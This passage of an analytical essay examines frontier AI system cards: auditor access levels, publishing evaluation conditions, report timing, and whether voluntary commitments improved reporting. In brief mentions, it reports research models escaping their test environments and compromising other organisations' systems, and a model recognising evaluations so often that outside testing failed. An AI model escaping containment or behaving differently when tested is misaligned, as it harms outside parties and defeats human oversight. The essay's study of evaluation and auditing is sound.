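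| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

The access auditors need depends on which condition they are checking. At AAL-1, they can switch safety classifiers on and off, so they can check a claim about safeguards directly, but they can't reliably find runs that a developer discarded. At AAL-2, they see samples of the testing logs and rerun some of the developer's tests. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a hypothetical launch in which a team planned ten runs and averaged five. With AAL-2 access, auditors would probably find the other five in the logs.

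Sampling has limits, though. Suppose a developer cherry-picked its results on two of 20 tests, and auditors examine the logs of five tests chosen at random. They miss both with probability

(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.55,

so they have only a 45% chance of finding either. If they examined ten tests, the chance would be about 76%.

Auditors and developers may also want to keep secrets from each other. A secure computing environment lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind testing (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). This would help prevent question leaks and model theft,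 but someone would still have to report the scaffold and the number of attempts.

### Access is not yet evidence

Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes this and considers the assessors credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

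Even full access would not alone inform the public, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. The Cato Institute similarly objects that the White House's framework for vetting models is unpublished, so outsiders have to take the government's and the companies' word for what happened.

Cotra makes the fullest case for publishing the evidence itself. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

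Brundage and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that transparency alone can't create justified trust because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Cotra accepts some secrecy in practice. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for evaluation conditions than for overall judgements of risk. A statement such as "One attempt per task, with no tasks excluded" is precise enough for an auditor to verify and harmless enough for a developer to publish. It makes sense to publish such statements and have auditors verify them, and to reserve private access for the prompts, tools and test questions that are sensitive.

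### Should reports come with releases?

A different objection is to the timing of disclosures. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, an August 2025 post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues against requiring them before a company can release a model. If a missing section can delay a launch, staff will be under pressure to finish it on time, even if they do it badly, and safety researchers will spend their time inefficiently. Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from models that companies use internally. Tying reports to public releases could suggest that an unreleased model is safe, and it makes reporting on such a model awkward.

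Later events support the point about internal use. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got outside their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught such incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

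Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports, or a deadline of perhaps a month after release. Under this proposal, companies would also report on an internal model if it was much more capable than their public ones and had been in use for some time. The main drawback, Greenblatt acknowledges, is that a risky model could be in use before anyone reports on it. Until then, evidence about an older model has to stand in for evidence about the newer one. That works if progress is gradual and safety measures have a margin, ideally enough to cover the models a company might train in the next six months. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that AI progress appeared to be accelerating, which would make such a margin harder to maintain.

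These arguments are much stronger for long risk analyses than for evaluation conditions. People start comparing scores the day a model comes out, and a score without its conditions can mislead them. The conditions are also quick to write. A developer could publish them with the scores and release the risk analysis a month later, if legal deadlines such as California's allow it.

### Does criticism punish the open developers?

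Auditing cards could also make reporting worse. An auditor can only find fault with what a developer has published, so a detailed card gives critics plenty of material, while a developer that publishes nothing may escape attention. Companies could conclude that it is safer not to publish.

Companies that disclose more already face more scrutiny. The October 2025 STREAM audit left out companies that had published too little to assess, and Simula aimed its harshest criticism at Anthropic, one of the more open developers. Users could object to Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and a company that said nothing might have avoided the complaints. But the complaints did lead Anthropic to change course.

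Auditors can reduce the penalty for openness by judging the act of disclosure separately from what it reveals. STREAM does this when it gives credit for admitting a weakness in a test. Holz also credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but writes that outsiders had no way to verify them. Auditors can also give a zero to companies that publish no system card.

Critics could also pair each criticism with a demand that less open rivals disclose the same information. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 reveals that it discarded four failed runs. A critic could say that this inflated the score, then name a rival that hasn't said whether it discarded any runs and call on it to do so. The rival's silence isn't proof of anything, since it may not have discarded any, but it could answer in one sentence, and a refusal would be informative. Critics should never be more hostile to a company for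 publishing a poor card than for publishing none, or a cautious company would sensibly publish nothing.

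## Have the commitments since 2024 improved reporting, or only lengthened the documents?

Anthropic's system cards have grown several times longer since May 2024, and other leading developers now publish long ones too. It is much less clear whether the cards have also become more complete, because apparently nobody has used a single checklist to score how frontier cards from before and after that date report evaluation conditions. The partial evidence gives little reason to credit the commitments with the added length or any gain in completeness.

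### How much longer?

Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards by September 2026, an average of about 21,600 words per document. They report a higher average of 30,700 words for a system card, which can cover at most 15 of the documents. They don't explain the difference, but they probably left the shorter model cards out of the higher average, because they give the total for "model and system cards" and the average for "system cards". If 14 system cards averaged 30,700 words, the other eight documents would average fewer than 6,000.

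The collection can't show growth since the Seoul summit either, because the oldest of the 28 models now covered on the team's website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, is OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), published two months before the Seoul commitments, has 42 pages. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

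| Date | Models | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 42 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | just over 40 |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | about 120 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | more than 200 |

Anthropic's model cards didn't become much longer until Claude 4, a year after the Seoul summit, so the timing doesn't fit the idea that Seoul made them longer. A month after the summit, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed its previous best model, and described it in the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* "rather than a new model card". The updated edition of the *Claude 3 Model Card*, first published in March, lists a second addendum from that October. The next full card, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about as long as the one from before Seoul.

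Campsie and colleagues found that Anthropic's documents are the longest on average, so they aren't typical. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, fewer than the average system card. Google splits its reporting across a model card, a separate report on severe risks and pages on methods, so the length of its model card alone would understate how much it publishes.

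### Where the extra pages went

The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what fills a long document.

| Section | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 65 | 44% |
| Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy | 25 | 17% |
| Hacking ability | 14 | 10% |
| Abstract and introduction | 9 | 6% |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 9 | 6% |
| Model welfare | 9 | 6% |
| Safety of agents | 7 | 5% |
| Honesty | 5 | 3% |
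| Reward hacking | 4 | 3% |

Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in a task. Anthropic uses 26 of the alignment pages to describe "white-box" work, in which researchers study the activity inside the model as well as its answers. That subsection is longer than the section on biological weapons and other severe risks.

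Claude 4's card, published four months earlier, had about 120 pages, roughly 30 of them on alignment. The whole document grew by about 27 pages and the alignment section by 35, so the rest shrank slightly, from about 90 pages to 82.

An auditor using STREAM would see little of this growth, because the checklist covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which fall within the 25 pages on the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 35 additional pages on alignment are useful, since a model's behaviour matters more when it works for hours without supervision, but they don't include details such as how many attempts the model got on a virology test.

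A longer card can also report more conditions without becoming more complete. Suppose the card for Heron 1, the predecessor of the invented model Heron 2, has 40 pages on 10 tests and gives the scaffold and number of attempts for 4 of them. Heron 2's card has 150 pages on 40 tests and gives both for 16. Readers can interpret 16 scores instead of 4, but completeness is still 40%, and the number of scores they can't interpret has risen from 6 to 24.

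Longer cards are also harder to read in full. A blogger who reviews each major Anthropic card writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that with 319 pages you have to "skip over various things". If someone who does this regularly skips parts, most policymakers will read the summary at best. Nostalgebraist made an earlier complaint, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, about the reasoning in a 120-page card. The card had plenty of statistics and methodology, but nostalgebraist could defend its conclusions only by supposing that Anthropic had other reasons it hadn't published.

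### Scores from before and after Seoul

STREAM dates from August 2025, and the audit that applied it in October 2025 covered only cards from the previous spring. Two older scoring schemes cover documents from before and after May 2024, but neither was designed to measure change in system cards.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on how fully they described the circumstances of an evaluation. Only three clearly date from before May 2024, and they average 0.92 out of 2, compared with 0.85 for the other 17. This is almost no evidence about system cards, because none of the three early documents, from Mistral, Apollo Research and Cohere, is a system card. The sample dates the Claude 3 card to October 2024, when Anthropic added the second addendum, but the original card came out in March. Moving it to the earlier group makes the averages 0.89 and 0.86. Scores for Google DeepMind's reports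 alone differ by far more than those two averages do.

The study of social impacts by Reuel and colleagues is much larger. Reports on the 52 models released in the four quarters before the quarter of the Seoul summit averaged 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 3. Reports on the 77 models released in the four quarters after that quarter averaged 0.42. The score for detail on bias fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.36. Scores were higher in the last quarter of the data, but including it raises the later average only to 0.45.

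The later documents do contain less on these seven topics, but this decline could be partly due to a change in the mix of developers. The scale also doesn't record scaffolds, attempts or exclusions, so if a developer stopped reporting its carbon emissions and started reporting its scaffolds, the study would show only a decline in reporting.

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues write that "by some analyses, reporting quality has declined over time". They cite the social impacts study and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rewrote or adapted most of its indicators from the previous edition. The quoted sentence comes from a passage about how companies report outside assessments of their models, and neither source tracked that reporting over time. Both found less disclosure of some kinds, but they don't show that developers describe their tests less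 fully than they used to.

There is even less evidence for the opposite view. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* mentions in its limitations section an "overall impression" that reports are becoming more detailed over time. Its three auditors have read many cards closely, so their impression deserves some weight, but they scored only three cards, published within eleven weeks of one another.

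### Signs of better and worse reporting

xAI's reporting has clearly improved, whatever has happened to the average across developers. xAI published no system card for Grok 3 and a late one for Grok 4. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

Developers also correct their cards in public. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The original labels wrongly implied that the scores came from the model without the extra filters. The error was serious for anyone interested in safeguards, and readers could learn of it from the change log. The update notes in the Claude 3 card list only the two addenda.

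Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI state the number of attempts and which safeguards were active for many tests. Only a check of their older cards would show whether this is a large improvement on early 2024 or whether the developers already reported much of this information then.

Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* raises a concern about an Anthropic card whose finding on whether the model could do research autonomously rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions, because formal tests no longer gave a clear answer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't produce meaningful results because the model recognised too often that it was being tested.

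Anthropic disclosed both problems, so its reporting could score well even as the tests became less informative. A staff survey also has evaluation conditions to report, such as the exact questions, who chose the 16 respondents and how long they had used the model. STREAM has no items for those, so when a developer replaces a benchmark with a survey, the checklist covers less of the evaluation.

### Did the commitments cause any of it?

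If the commitments worked, reporting should have improved most on the topics they name. The White House text of September 2023 includes a commitment to report effects on fairness and bias. Yet Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias became less frequent and less detailed at Meta, Google and Anthropic, all of which had made White House commitments. One developer they interviewed said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay", which suggests that a change in politics outweighed the written commitment.

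Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments mention scaffolds, attempts or exclusions. If developers now report these more fully, the commitments can have helped only indirectly, perhaps by making it normal to publish a system card at all.

Companies that signed the commitments at Seoul score slightly higher than companies that didn't, but the difference is hard to interpret. Reuel and colleagues' main table of social-impact scores has 16 developers, eight of which signed. The signatories average 0.75 and the others 0.57, but without Google and Meta the signatories' average falls to 0.58. DeepSeek, which did not sign, scored 0.77, higher than OpenAI (0.74) or Anthropic (0.51). The scores also cover models from before the summit.

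The numbers are smaller still for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 transparency index, three of the eight Seoul signatories and one of the five other companies got the point for publishing risk evaluations at release. If one more non-signatory had published, the two groups' rates would have been almost equal.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that, among models anyone can download, safety terms were more common in cards from Meta and Google, which signed the commitments, than in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. But the paper counts keywords, and it notes that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of testing, so a card could score well with a page of such warnings.

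Companies also choose whether to sign, and those that already report more have less to lose by promising to. The check by Wang and colleagues suggests that a company's type predicts its reporting much better than the fact that it signed. All five companies that got the point for reporting safety evaluations were among the first seven signatories. None of the nine that signed later got it, although they had made much the same promise. Some of those nine, such as IBM and Nvidia, are not mainly known for frontier models and had fewer dangerous abilities to test.

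Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*. In July 2024, a year after the White House commitments, she asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less progress on public reporting.

Legal requirements are a strong candidate explanation for the changes in system cards in 2026, but a weaker one for those in 2025. Anthropic's cards had tripled in length by May 2025, before the EU published its Code of Practice and California passed SB 53. Companies knew by then that the EU's rules would begin to apply that August, so they may have been preparing. xAI published its first extensive card 27 months after it signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul, but only eight months after SB 53 took effect and in the same month that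 the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. That timing fits a response to law better than a response to the Seoul commitments, although one company's timing could have other causes.

Business motives matter too. One for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", a list that doesn't include voluntary commitments. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported of the seven topics, and another interviewee linked this to corporate customers' fear for their reputations. Reuel and colleagues conducted only ten interviews, all anonymous, but people have little reason to invent an unflattering motive for their own employer.

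Outside criticism has quickly changed some disclosures. Anthropic, for example, reversed its policy on Fable 5's hidden safeguard within two days. But critics can only object to what they notice, and they rarely notice when a system card omits the number of discarded runs.

System cards have probably grown longer mostly because models have become more capable. Campsie and colleagues say that developers often introduce new tests because the old ones no longer capture the abilities or risks they care about. It takes more pages to report on a model that can hack, run long tasks and recognise a test than on one that only answers questions. But greater capability doesn't explain why developers with similarly able models publish such different amounts, and adding tests doesn't make the description of any one test more complete.

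One fairly direct sign that a voluntary commitment shaped a card is in the abstract of the Claude 3 card, where Anthropic says that the card includes the catastrophic risk assessments "we committed to in our Responsible Scaling Policy". That policy was Anthropic's own, included specific tests, and came eight months before the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to publish similar frameworks. If the Seoul commitments have improved system cards, they have most likely done so through those frameworks, because the frameworks specify which tests a company's staff should run.

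### Will system cards get worse?

One forecast from the AI safety community is that system cards will get worse by default, for several reasons. Developers may rely on AI to write the cards when it is no longer obviously bad at the task but is only barely good enough. They may also run more of their tests on earlier versions of a model, partly because automation speeds up development. Outsiders will have less time to check each card, and the cards' writers will rely more on private information as their companies guard secrets more closely.

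The forecaster worries most about incentives. If models become more dangerous, a company that wants to call the risk low will have to mislead people more. It will also gain more by misleading them, because an honest system card might lead the company's own government to slow it down, alarm foreign governments and the public, or cause staff protests.

Other developments could improve reporting. AI can rerun experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can. Companies may put more work into system cards as the stakes rise, and rivals, governments and independent researchers will have more reason to examine them.

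Frequent releases already leave reviewers little time. Free Systems lists six Anthropic releases between April and September 2026, counting the paired models as one. A reviewer who spent a month on each card would have had no time to review OpenAI's. Developers also commonly test earlier versions of their models, but they were already doing that in 2025, so it isn't clear evidence of a decline.

Under the argument about incentives, a company that wanted to understate risk through weak elicitation would gain most from saying little about prompts, scaffolds and attempts in its dangerous-capability tests. It would have much less reason to hide them in coding benchmarks, where a generous scaffold helps sell the model. If elicitation reporting became thinner for bioweapons tests than for coding tests over the same period, that would support the forecast. Thinner reporting on both would more likely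 mean that staff were short of time. The forecast has no date or measure, so nobody could tell whether it had come true without a comparison like this.

### A study that could settle the question

Reuel and colleagues leave tracking completeness over time to future work on their Evaluation Cards database. That database often lacks details that developers publish only in their system cards, so a study would have to score the system cards themselves to settle whether reporting has improved.

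A study of whether the commitments improved reporting should start before July 2023, when leading developers made promises to the White House. A comparison that starts in early 2024 has no period without a promise. The study would need at least four periods: before the White House commitments, between them and the Seoul commitments, from Seoul to the end of 2025, and from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. It should use each card as first published, because later corrections would make the original look better than it was. A major model released without a card should score zero, because otherwise a developer could raise its average by publishing only its good cards.

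Two people would independently mark how each test is reported, using STREAM's six items on elicitation and performance, plus one for excluded tasks and discarded runs. They should compare tests of the same kind, such as biology benchmarks, because agent tests have more conditions to report and have become more common. Someone should first remove dates and company names, though the scores and model names would often reveal them.

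To separate the effect of signing from general change, the researchers could compare how much each group improved. Suppose signatories went from 30% to 50% complete while other developers went from 15% to 30%. The signatories gained 20 points, but 15 of those might have come anyway, so the estimated effect of signing is

(50 − 30) − (30 − 15) = 5 points.

This assumes that signatories and non-signatories would have improved by the same amount without the commitments. That is doubtful, because many of the non-signatories are Chinese companies or non-profits that have different customers and are subject to different laws.

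The researchers could avoid that problem with a second comparison, within each card, by scoring items that the commitments name, such as limitations and bias, alongside items that they don't, such as attempts and exclusions. If both kinds improved equally, the commitments probably weren't the cause, but they would look much more effective if only the named items improved.

There may be too few cards to detect a modest effect. For a study to have an 80% chance of finding a real difference between two periods, each period needs roughly

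n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

cards, where s is the standard deviation of the cards' scores and d is the difference. If scores vary by 20 points, 16 cards per period are enough to detect a 20-point improvement, but a 10-point improvement takes 64. Frontier developers had probably not published 64 cards by May 2024. Cards from one developer also resemble one another, so each adds less information than the formula assumes. A study of every card ever published could therefore confirm a large improvement but might miss a small one.

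Scores alone wouldn't explain why a company added or dropped a detail. To find out why, researchers could interview the people who wrote the cards, or ask an auditor with inside access to compare drafts with the published versions. If someone had left a note to add the number of attempts "for SB 53" or "because a reviewer complained," that would be better evidence of the cause than any comparison of average scores.

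The study should also test whether readers benefit from the extra pages. Researchers could give policy staff 20 minutes with an old card or a new one and ask them how many attempts the model got on a particular test, whether its safeguards were on, and which tasks the developer left out. If people with the 319-page card answered fewer questions correctly than people with the 42-page one, the longer document would have made reporting worse for them, even if it contained every answer.
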